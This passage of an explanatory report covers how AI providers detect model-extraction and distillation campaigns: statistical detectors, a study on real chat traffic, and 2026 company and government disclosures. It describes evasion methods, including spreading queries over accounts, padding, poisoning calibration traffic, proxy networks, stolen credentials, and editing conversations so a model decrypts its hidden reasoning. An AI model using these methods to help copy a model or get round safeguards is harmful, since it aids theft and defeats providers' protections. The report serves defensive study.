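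4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards any that are more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests how well the rest fit a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. If the fit is too poor, it raises an alarm.

The reasoning behind step 4 is that distances between random points in a bounded space are close to normally distributed, and Juuti and colleagues expected ordinary customers' images to behave similarly. They measure the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

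W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the positions that sorted values from a normal distribution would be expected to take. *W* is close to 1 when the distances match those positions. A fixed step size produces many nearly equal distances, which pull *W* down. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold that the defender chooses.

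On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA raised no false alarms with a threshold of 0.96. It detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attackers had used up their 100 real images. It detected a third attack, which starts with 5,000 random images, after 5,560 queries.

PRADA had more difficulty with traffic signs. At thresholds of 0.87 and 0.90, it missed one attack because the attack's larger steps happened to produce distances like those between real photographs. At 0.94, it caught the attack after 440 queries but also flagged many innocent sequences in which a car photographs the same sign several times as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues therefore concluded that PRADA might not suit every service.

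They also estimated that an attacker who knew the method would need to add three to ten dummy queries for every useful one to keep the distances looking normal. Splitting the queries among enough accounts would be simpler, since PRADA checks each customer's queries separately.

SEAT, a detector from 2021, flags an account that sends too many pairs of similar images, instead of testing the whole distribution of distances. It judges similarity with an encoder, a model that turns each image into a list of numbers. Zhao and colleagues explain that the encoder undergoes adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered inputs. According to Liu and colleagues, SEAT's developers reported that it flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts across 13 sets of images, and that attackers who adapted to it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

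### Attackers who send natural images

PRADA and SEAT both rely on attackers making new images from old ones. The Knockoff nets attack avoids this by sending real photographs from a public collection. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the attack with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large database of everyday images. The copy of a traffic-sign classifier was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the original, even though none of ImageNet's categories matched the signs.

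Atli and colleagues then trained a filter to separate the attacker's photographs from the kind of image the model was built for. The filter classifies each image separately, so spreading the attack over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. How well the filter works depends on how specialised the model is.

| What the protected model classifies | Attack images caught | Innocent images flagged |
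|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 1% |
| Retina scans | 99% | 1% |
| Bird species | 93% | 7% |
| 256 kinds of everyday object | 63% | 44% |

A photograph of a dog is off-topic for a service that reads traffic signs, but not for one that recognises everyday objects. Atli and colleagues also argued that an attacker who knows a model's task can collect relevant images and send queries that look like a customer's. They didn't test this, but a filter for off-topic images seems unlikely to catch an attacker who sends only relevant ones. *D-ADD* (2025) later compared PRADA's distances for ordinary queries with those for Knockoff nets, and judged PRADA unsuitable against this type of attack.

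The problem is worse for a general chatbot, because customers ask it about almost anything. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MISLEADER* that looking for queries unlike the training data becomes unreliable, because large models are trained on vast amounts of varied public data and attackers may have similarly broad data.

The breadth of the queries is another possible signal. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that extraction queries tend to cover all of a classifier's categories, while a normal series covers far fewer. The system keeps a running total of how much of each category the queries have explored, so evidence can accumulate even if every image looks natural. A chatbot has no fixed list of categories, but its provider can still compare the mix of subjects in new traffic with the usual mix.

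### Maximum mean discrepancy

Liu and colleagues make this comparison for text. They use a sentence encoder, a small language model that turns each query into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each embedding is a point in a space where queries with similar meanings are close together. The detector compares the set of points from a traffic window with the set from earlier innocent traffic.

To compare two points *x* and *y*, the detector uses a similarity function called a kernel:

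k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as the distance ‖x − y‖ grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Liu and colleagues base σ on the typical distance between innocent queries, and average the results for half, one, two and four times that value so that the test doesn't depend on one choice of σ.

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, combines these similarities into one number for two whole samples. For *m* reference queries *x* and *n* incoming queries *y*, its estimated square is

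MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference queries, and the second is the same average for the incoming window. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference query and an incoming one. If both samples come from the same distribution, queries are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so the terms roughly cancel. If the samples occupy different regions, the third term subtracts little and MMD² is large.

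In a toy example, each query is a single number, the reference queries are 0 and 1, and σ is 1. The similarity is then 0.61 for queries one unit apart, 0.14 for two units, 0.01 for three and almost zero beyond that.

| Incoming queries | Average within reference | Average within window | Average between the two | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.003 | 1.21 |

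In the first row, the four distances between the samples are 1, 2, 0 and 1, so the average similarity is (0.61 + 0.14 + 1 + 0.61)/4, or 0.59. The two windows have the same internal spread and differ only in their position relative to the reference. With so few points, the estimate is very noisy and can be negative, which is one reason the detector needs large windows.

The defender sets the threshold using only innocent traffic, so they don't need an example of an attack. The software draws 1,000 pairs of innocent batches, calculates MMD² for each pair, and sets the threshold at the value that 95% of the pairs stay below. When a new window arrives, the software compares it with 20 innocent batches of the same size and raises an alarm if the average MMD² is above the threshold. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.3 would pass the first window and flag the second.

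Although 5% of innocent pairs exceed the threshold, Liu and colleagues got far fewer than 5% false positives because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than a single one. The false positive rate was 5.3% when they used only one reference batch per window and around 1% or lower when they used five or more.

### Results on fourteen pairs of datasets

Liu and colleagues paired fourteen sets of attack queries with innocent ones. The attack queries came from four published methods for copying language models. One method used generated medical questions, another used reading-test questions wrapped in a template, a third used passages selected from Wikipedia, and the fourth used either random words or ordinary Wikipedia text. The innocent queries included medical questions from real chats, film reviews, news articles and standard language tests.

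For each pair, they set aside 80% of the innocent queries as the reference and used the other 20% to measure false alarms. Each window held 1,500 queries. Some windows contained only innocent queries, some contained only attack queries, and the rest contained a mixture to imitate an attacker who adds cover traffic or uses many accounts. They adapted older detectors to the same embeddings and windows for comparison.

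| Detector | Innocent windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% | At 25% | Pure attack traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance scores how far each query lies from the centre of innocent traffic, adjusting for how much that traffic varies in each direction. It detected more attacks at a 5% share, but it also flagged one innocent window in seven. On five of the pairs, lowering MMD's threshold from the 95th to the 90th percentile also raised detection at a 5% share, from 74.4% to 83.6%, but increased false positives from zero to 1.6%.

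A version of PRADA closer to the original did even worse. It flagged 51.6% of innocent streams and 49.0% of attack streams, so its alarms did not help distinguish the two. SEAT flagged 14.3% of innocent accounts and 15.0% of attackers. Sentences written by people or generated by a model don't show the regular spacing that reveals altered images.

The MMD result depended little on the encoder. Across five encoders, false positives stayed between 0.3% and 1.7%, although detection at a 5% share ranged from 52.0% to 72.1%. Scoring took about a third of a second per window, so computing time is unlikely to rule out the method.

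### Dilution and window size

Detection drops quickly as innocent queries dilute the attack. MMD measures the distance between the average positions of two samples, in a space that the kernel defines. If a share ρ of the window consists of attack queries, that average moves only ρ times as far as it would for pure attack traffic. Squaring the distance gives

expected MMD² = ρ² × (MMD² for pure attack traffic)

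When extraction queries make up 10% of a window, the signal is 1/100 of its full size, and at 5% it is 1/400. Larger windows help because the random variation in MMD² between innocent samples is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on five pairs.

| Queries in the window | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% attack share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2% | 4.8% |
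| 1,500 | 74.4% | 93.6% |

Detection at a 5% share is higher here than in the main results because these five pairs were easier than the full set of fourteen.

Because the formula squares the attack's share of traffic, an attack with one-tenth the share requires a hundred times as many queries for the same signal-to-noise ratio. By this estimate, detecting a 1% share as reliably as Liu and colleagues detected a 10% share would take a window of about 150,000 queries, and a 0.1% share would take 15 million. A busy provider may have that much traffic, but the estimate assumes that innocent traffic doesn't change. In windows that large, even a slight change in what customers ask could produce a larger signal than the attack.

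The provider can instead use narrower windows. If it can isolate the attacker's accounts, the attack makes up a larger share of the queries in the window, and a small window is enough. When that share was 50% or more, detection stayed near 100% at every window size tested. However, it is difficult to know which accounts belong together.

### Attackers who choose less conspicuous queries

Liu and colleagues let the attacker adapt to the detector to a limited extent. They took one attack, which queries a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative with Wikipedia passages in order to copy it, and changed how the attack selected those passages. One version penalised queries that raised the MMD score, and the other gave priority to queries close to innocent traffic.

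| Query selection | Detected at 5% attack share | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.0% | 76.4% | 78.3% |
| Penalty for a high MMD score | 70.0% | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Close to innocent traffic | 78.0% | 67.1% | 70.9% |

The detector still caught every version at shares of 10% and above. The less conspicuous versions also gave the attacker a considerably less accurate copy. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%, which the original copy beat by about 26 percentage points and the less conspicuous ones by about 17.

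The experiment covered only one task and two fairly simple evasion methods. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker could choose queries from a larger pool or paraphrase them. Real film reviews would also be inconspicuous and useful for copying this model, much like the on-topic images that Atli and colleagues described.

### Attack queries in the reference traffic

The threshold is based on the assumption that the reference traffic contains no attack queries. A provider that builds its reference from last month's logs can't be sure of this, because an attack may already have been under way. To test the effect, Liu and colleagues mixed attack queries into the reference and recalculated the threshold.

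| Attack share of the reference | Innocent windows flagged | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The same formula explains these seemingly erratic results. MMD² depends on the size of the difference between the attack's share of the window and its share of the reference, regardless of which is larger. A window with no attack queries is as far from a reference containing 5% attack queries as a window with 5% attack queries is from a clean reference, so the detector flags about 60% of windows in both cases. An attack is almost undetectable when its share of the window matches its share of the reference.

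An attacker could exploit the calibration period by starting early and keeping the volume steady. Khilar found that a campaign that grew slowly during the calibration weeks sharply reduced the detection rate of every detector in the study, two of them to almost zero. Liu and colleagues recommend starting from a trusted set of queries and controlling what gets added later. But a fixed reference set goes out of date as customers' interests shift, so the provider has to keep adding recent traffic and checking that it contains no extraction queries.

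### Why academic datasets may flatter the detector

In most of the fourteen pairs, the innocent queries come from one academic dataset and the attack queries from another source. The detector may therefore be picking up differences between types of text, such as film reviews and Wikipedia articles, rather than signs of extraction. The results for individual pairs support this concern.

| Innocent queries | Attack queries | Detected at 5% attack share | At 10% |
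|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Selected Wikipedia passages | 100% | 100% |
| Reading-test questions (SQuAD) | The same kind of question in a fixed template | 100% | 100% |
| Medical questions from real chats | Generated medical questions | 46.7% | 100% |
| Reading-test questions (SQuAD) | Text from Wikipedia | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | Text from Wikipedia | 4.0% | 51.3% |

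Both SQuAD and BoolQ draw on Wikipedia, so in the last two rows the attack resembles innocent traffic in subject and style, and detection at a 5% share almost disappears. An attacker can try to match innocent traffic in this way, so the average of 59.0% over all fourteen pairs isn't a prediction for any particular attack.

The false positive rate may also be lower than it would be in real use. Each innocent window was drawn at random from the same dataset as the reference, so the two could differ only by chance. Real traffic changes over time, and one customer's queries don't resemble a random sample of everyone's. A customer might ask about tax law all week, or about a single piece of software. A provider that applied the test to individual accounts might find that many differ greatly from the average.

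The number of windows also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A false alarm rate of 0.3% is about six false alarms in 2,100 innocent windows, but those windows reuse queries from a few datasets, so they are not independent. Khilar treats the week as the independent unit for this reason. In Khilar's data, 960 windows produced no false alarms, but they came from only 24 weeks, so they could rule out only a false alarm rate above about 12%.

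### A test on real conversations

Khilar used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The main part of the study covers about a million messages from 98,331 network addresses over 56 weeks and treats each address as an account. Khilar added campaigns of 50 accounts that together sent about 1,640 queries a week. No account in a campaign was busier than a typical user, so the accounts could not be identified by how many queries each one sent.

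The table compares MMD with Khilar's own detector, which looks for groups of accounts with a shared pattern. Both used thresholds set from earlier weeks, with a target false alarm rate of 1%. A detection counted only if the alarm went off when the campaign was present and not when it was absent.

| Source of the campaign's prompts | MMD | Khilar's group detector |
|---|---|---|
| Generated mathematics problems | 60% | 93% |
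| Generated programming tasks | 32% | 62% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Real users' prompts on a narrow topic | 27% | 12% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms | 11.6% | 0.7% |

MMD missed many of the campaigns, even though they made up 14–50% of the accounts in a window, a large share compared with the earlier experiments. Khilar used a different encoder and a stricter threshold, so the study isn't an exact replication. The stricter threshold should have reduced false alarms, but MMD produced far more than Liu and colleagues found.

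According to Khilar, innocent users coordinate without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send similar prompts from several accounts. An extraction campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than all of these innocent groups. Calibrating the detection threshold on randomly mixed queries breaks up the groups, so the threshold doesn't allow for them. Khilar therefore keeps past weeks of queries intact when setting thresholds.

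The group detector summarises the topics of each account's queries, measures how they depart from the previous four weeks of traffic, searches for accounts that depart in a similar way, and scores the most coherent group against those it found in earlier weeks. Adding natural prompts to every account in the campaign cut the first version's detection from 85% to 21–24%. This padding made each account's departure smaller but left its direction largely unchanged, so Khilar responded with a version that compares only directions.

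Khilar then finalized the detector designs and tested them once on 17 later weeks. They caught unpadded campaigns built from datasets in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. The version that compares directions still caught padded campaigns in 50–96% of weeks, while two other detectors of the same family caught none.

These results have serious limits. Innocent groups that ran a standard mathematics test through 3 or 10 accounts set off the first version in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. That version detects a coordinated change of topic, which a company evaluating the model before buying it can also produce. No detector combined an acceptable false alarm rate with useful detection when a campaign made up 2.5% of accounts or less, and a campaign using 50 of 100,000 accounts would make up only 0.05%.

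For some campaigns, no test based on queries alone could do well. Suppose a group of real customers sends the same kinds of queries as the campaign in a fraction π of weeks. If a test catches the campaign with probability β, it must also flag the customers with probability β when they appear, so its false alarm rate is at least πβ. A provider that accepts a false alarm rate of at most α therefore has

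β ≤ α / π

If legitimate customers send queries indistinguishable from an extraction campaign's in one week in ten, a provider that tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks can catch the campaign at most 10% of the time. Attackers who relay real users' requests come close to this case.

Here too, evading detection made extraction less effective. Khilar trained a small student model on each campaign's answers, and the campaigns that escaped every detector improved its mathematics at most 42% as much as a detectable campaign did. The student lacked the skill to begin with, and a capable one might need less help.

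Query patterns may be most useful once a provider has a lead. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, searching for similar departures recovered 96–100% of the group, although this relied on knowing the campaign's size and on a threshold tuned on the test data. AI companies often get such leads from payment and network details.

### Attempts to recover training data

The experiments above all concern copying a model's capabilities. None included an attempt to recover memorised text, so their detection rates can't be applied to training-data extraction. Any estimate of how well these methods would detect it has to be based on how the known extraction attacks behave.

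The first obstacle is the volume of other queries. The researchers who recovered most of *Harry Potter* from Gemini 2.5 Pro had to ask it to continue 171 times. Those requests would make up 11% of a window of 1,500 queries, which might be visible, but only about 0.1% of 150,000. The provider would have to examine accounts separately, and even then, a customer writing a long story also asks the model to continue repeatedly.

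Some extraction attempts leave an obvious pattern. The same researchers submitted 5,179 altered versions of a request before GPT-4.1 complied, and searching for pairs of similar queries, as SEAT does, seems well suited to finding such attempts. The prompts that made ChatGPT abandon its conversational style might also stand out if an attacker sent thousands of them. Detection in both cases would need testing against innocent repetition, such as software that repeatedly sends one template with small changes.

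Some extraction attempts would probably involve normal-looking queries. Someone who extracts a book by having a fine-tuned model expand plot summaries sends the same queries as a legitimate writing tool. MMD, PRADA and SEAT don't check the answers for memorised text, so the provider would have to match the answers against its training data to detect this kind of extraction.

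## How AI companies detect distillation campaigns

Khilar could identify nearly all of a campaign's accounts when given 30% of them. AI companies find those first accounts through records other than the queries themselves, such as who pays, which network the requests come from and when they arrive. In 2026, several companies and the US government described campaigns they had found. Their disclosures show which signals work in practice, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because they leave out campaigns that nobody noticed.

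### From one account to a campaign

Providers detect campaigns by looking for similarities between accounts that are rare among unrelated customers. Anthropic found accounts with the same payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing, and traced them to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Anthropic interpreted the pattern as load balancing, which means spreading the work over many accounts to finish faster and keep any one account from standing out. Anthropic also compares network addresses and request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt.

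A shared detail is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected if it is rare. Thousands of unrelated customers may send requests from the same cloud company's addresses, but few share a payment card. Comparing more accounts also produces more coincidental matches. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs to compare. If two unrelated accounts had a one in ten million chance of matching on some detail, the provider would find about 50,000 pairs that match by chance. Requiring a second, independent match with a chance of one in 10,000 would leave about five. Real details are rarely independent, though, because colleagues at one company may share a card, an office network and software.

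A program that groups linked accounts can also put unrelated ones together. If account A shares a card with B, and B shares an address with C, the program will group all three, although A and C share neither. A single address at a popular reseller could group thousands of unrelated accounts this way. Anthropic's February disclosure lists the signals but not the rule that combines them, so outsiders can't tell how Anthropic guards against such mistakes.

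Providers can also link accounts by their prompts. Any company with sales figures might send Anthropic's data-analyst prompt, which requests insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". Suppose a provider's software strips out the parts that vary, such as the subject and the data, and finds the same template 40,000 times in a month. If one account sent them all, the most likely explanation is a product with a fixed instruction. If 400 separately opened accounts sent about 100 each, an innocent explanation is less likely, because an ordinary business would have little apparent reason to divide its work like that. Shared payment cards or synchronised timing would make it less likely still.

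Anthropic also considers whether the prompts would produce output useful for training a student model. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind one of its completed answers and write it out step by step, which produces worked examples. In others, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the student learns from Claude's judgement without copying its text. But companies also use stronger models to grade answers when testing their own chatbots, so a grading prompt is weak evidence of distillation without links between accounts.

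### The disclosures of 2026

In February 2026, Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The same month, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had bypassed OpenAI's access restrictions by using intermediaries that hid where the requests came from.

Anthropic followed on February 23 with a report of 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

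The reported numbers were much larger by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) summarises its distillation cases. The largest campaign, which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the total Anthropic had reported in February for three companies combined.

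In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) have distilled American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. The agencies advise providers to watch for subscriptions used far more than their price would suggest, new accounts with maximum usage from the start, and traffic on the scale of a large business.

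On September 30, OpenAI described a distillation campaign from July, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that matched the same extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

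The campaigns differed greatly in how heavily they used each account. The figures for Alibaba come from The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, as disclosed in February | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | nearly 3 million | more than 3,500 | up to 860 |
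| Users OpenAI flagged on July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 |

A limit on requests per account might have slowed Alibaba's campaign, but it would not have affected users who sent four prompts each in two days.

OpenAI had a different advantage in July because the requests were far more distinctive than most distillation prompts. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning from users, but the operators copied the encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to decrypt it and write it out as plain text. Few customers would have an innocent reason to ask for that, so four prompts could be enough to identify a user.

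OpenAI dates the earliest observed activity to the first week of July, but it is unclear when its staff noticed it. They may have recognised it at the time, in which case OpenAI took about four weeks to stop a campaign it knew about. Or they may have found it in the logs weeks later, in which case OpenAI may have acted within days of discovering it.

### Blocking extraction without detecting it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 12, 2026) reports the most specific results so far. Anthropic got these results by combining detection with restrictions that work even if it never detects the attacker.

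The main restriction, which Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, closes a route to Claude's hidden reasoning. It applies to conversations over the API:

1. Claude reasons about a request, and the API returns the reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block.
2. The software sends the block back with the next message and the rest of the conversation, so that Claude can continue from its earlier reasoning.
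3. A distiller edits the earlier part of the conversation in a way that gets Claude to decrypt the block and print the reasoning.
4. The API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before the block match those that produced it. If they don't, it returns an error, or removes the block if the customer has chosen that option.

The check doesn't depend on the customer's identity or intent. It also catches legitimate software, such as programs that shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier turns, so Anthropic introduced it in stages. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, for example, it covers only API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because distillation-related abuse is most concentrated in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers every API account.

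On several models, a block of reasoning also works only for the account that created it and accounts linked to it, so banned distillers can no longer reuse the reasoning from their saved conversations on new accounts.

Anthropic uses a classifier to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the classifier works in two stages and has blocked requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language or to write it between particular tags. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits.

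Anthropic also makes repeated attempts more expensive. On September 24 it resumed charging for requests that its safeguards block, provided that the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. A distiller who tries thousands of wordings therefore pays for the failures. Anthropic acknowledges that innocent customers also pay when the classifier blocks their requests by mistake.

### What the October figures measure

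Four figures from October have circulated as evidence that detection works, and each measures something narrower.

Anthropic's classifier for blocking attempts to extract reasoning has a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. This is presumably the share of innocent requests that it blocks, since Anthropic uses the rate to decide whether to bill for blocked requests. The rate doesn't measure how often Anthropic wrongly links two accounts or wrongly accuses a customer of distillation, or how many extraction attempts the classifier misses.

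Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts. This number depends on how many accounts the distillers open as well as how many Anthropic finds. Two or three proxy networks the size of the 20,000-account one it described in February could make up the whole total.

Anthropic banned some accounts within two hours of the start of an attack. Fast bans limit how much those accounts can collect, but accounts that Anthropic doesn't catch can keep collecting. At the rate of Alibaba's busiest day, an account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, so ten thousand accounts would still collect around 700,000 exchanges before losing access. Their operators could then open more accounts.

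The most widely reported figure is a 90% to 99% fall in the data that distillers collect. *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, quotes a more precise figure, a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. The fall therefore applies to Claude's reasoning. Distillers can still collect its final answers and any summary of the reasoning that the service shows.

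In an experiment by Anthropic, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. Withholding the full reasoning made the student worse, but it could still program well.

Nobody knows how much data unnoticed campaigns collect, so the calculation can't include it. Suppose distillers extracted 1,000 units of reasoning before the new measures, and Anthropic knew about 800 of them. If the known part fell by 95%, to 40, and the unknown 200 stayed the same, the total would fall to 240, a reduction of 76%. The unknown part probably fell too, because the restrictions on editing conversations also apply to unnoticed distillers. But in October a distiller with an older account could still edit conversations on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

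Distillers may also have switched to another company's models, which would reduce the data extracted from Claude without reducing distillation overall. Anthropic warned that this would happen if other providers didn't build similar defences.

The evidence covered only about six weeks after the first restrictions took effect, and Anthropic described it as early. The company also said it had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to defeat the new measures. The figures are good evidence that the measures disrupt the methods distillers were already using.

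OpenAI published a comparable figure in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal testers extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra in 54.0% of attempts and from GPT-6.2 Astra in 0.2%. OpenAI had added a check similar to Anthropic's, which drops the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. It had also begun scanning the inputs that a model sends to software tools, because a model could leak its reasoning through them. These results don't show how often OpenAI would notice a failed attack.

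### How the operators respond

Banning an account rarely ends a campaign, because distillers buy access through proxy services, where a new account replaces each banned one. Anthropic calls these services' networks "hydra clusters", and the US agencies say the Chinese market calls the services "transfer stations". The proxies also serve customers who have nothing to do with distillation, and a provider that bans a whole cluster may cut them off too.

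Spreading requests over several kinds of access makes a campaign harder to see as a whole. Moonshot sent its 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts of different types, an average of more than 3,000 per account. According to the agencies, operators also switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. A request that fails on the provider's own API might go to a cloud platform and then to a reseller, each with its own customer records.

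Stolen credentials make accounts harder to link. ClawBeat lists stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys among the methods in Anthropic's September report. If every card belongs to a different victim, the accounts don't share a payment method, although banks will eventually report the fraud. Requests made with a stolen API key come through a real customer's account, which may have years of normal use.

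Some operators don't need to write prompts. One method was to reroute customers' requests to Claude without telling them. A person asks a Chinese company's chatbot a question, and the company passes it to Claude and can keep the answer for training. Because these prompts come from real users, and Khilar's detectors almost never flagged real users' prompts, a provider would have to rely on account data and volume. Other operators bought users' conversations from resellers, and a developer that only buys conversations has no account for the provider to find.

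The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, which also appears to be the purpose of the fake tools in Claude Code. But their advisory also reports that distillers already run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. For instance, a distiller could send the same questions with known answers through several routes and drop any route whose answers get worse. Altering answers can also do more harm than closing an account when a legitimate customer is flagged by mistake, because a customer who loses an account knows to appeal, while one who gets slightly worse answers may never find out.

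### Sharing information between companies

If a distiller splits a campaign across several providers, each has only part of the evidence. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It also says that industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of its February findings. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. OpenAI said other companies' models had the same vulnerability.

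Descriptions of a vulnerability are probably the most useful to share, because a company can fix the problem without finding any attackers. Account details become outdated faster. A network address or card number from a banned account may be useless a day later if the operator has replaced it.

The Forum also represents only part of the industry. Resellers and cloud platforms often know more than the model's developer about who sends a request, and the agencies want providers to compare activity with both. But resellers have little reason to expose their customers, and some sell anonymity. Even willing companies have to consider privacy and competition law before they share customer information with rivals. A business that one provider wrongly reports may also come under suspicion at several others.

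Providers also have a commercial incentive not to detect distillation, because they keep distillers as customers if they do nothing. Anthropic says it has lost meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose traffic amounted to trillions of tokens.

### Disputes over attribution and scale

Linking accounts can show that one operator probably controls them, but identifying the company behind them takes more evidence. Anthropic says it used request metadata to identify specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could examine it. Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to make the evidence available, but its February post describes the metadata without showing any. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product roadmap,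 which is weaker evidence because AI companies release models so often.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Johnson points out in CyberScoop that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution, and OpenAI declined to share more for security reasons. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, but the article includes no reply.

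The government advisory has two problems. It states that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but its list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1's release that January. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the advisory may only have the dates wrong. Its list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. Neither problem shows that the main accusation is false, but both make the details less reliable.

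The number of exchanges is also an uncertain measure of distillation. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Claude Code for its own software development. This broke Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but a programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug isn't necessarily collecting training data. Developers might also query Claude to compare it with their own models. The published totals don't separate these uses from distillation.

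Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses how much Chinese companies gain from American models, and notes that prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text compared with a large model's training data, but they are nearly 29 times the 5,231 prompts that Libon and colleagues used to improve a student model. Whether the campaign mattered depends on which answers DeepSeek kept and how it used them, and Anthropic can't see either in its logs.

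Critics have also questioned the companies' motives. Anthropic used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips, saying that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depended in significant part on capabilities they had extracted from American models. Fortune (2026) compared the accusation with Anthropic's own copyright dispute, in which authors alleged that the company had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, or around $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The comparison is relevant to whether Anthropic is in a good position to complain, but not to whether its detectors identified the right accounts.

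### Customers who look like distillers

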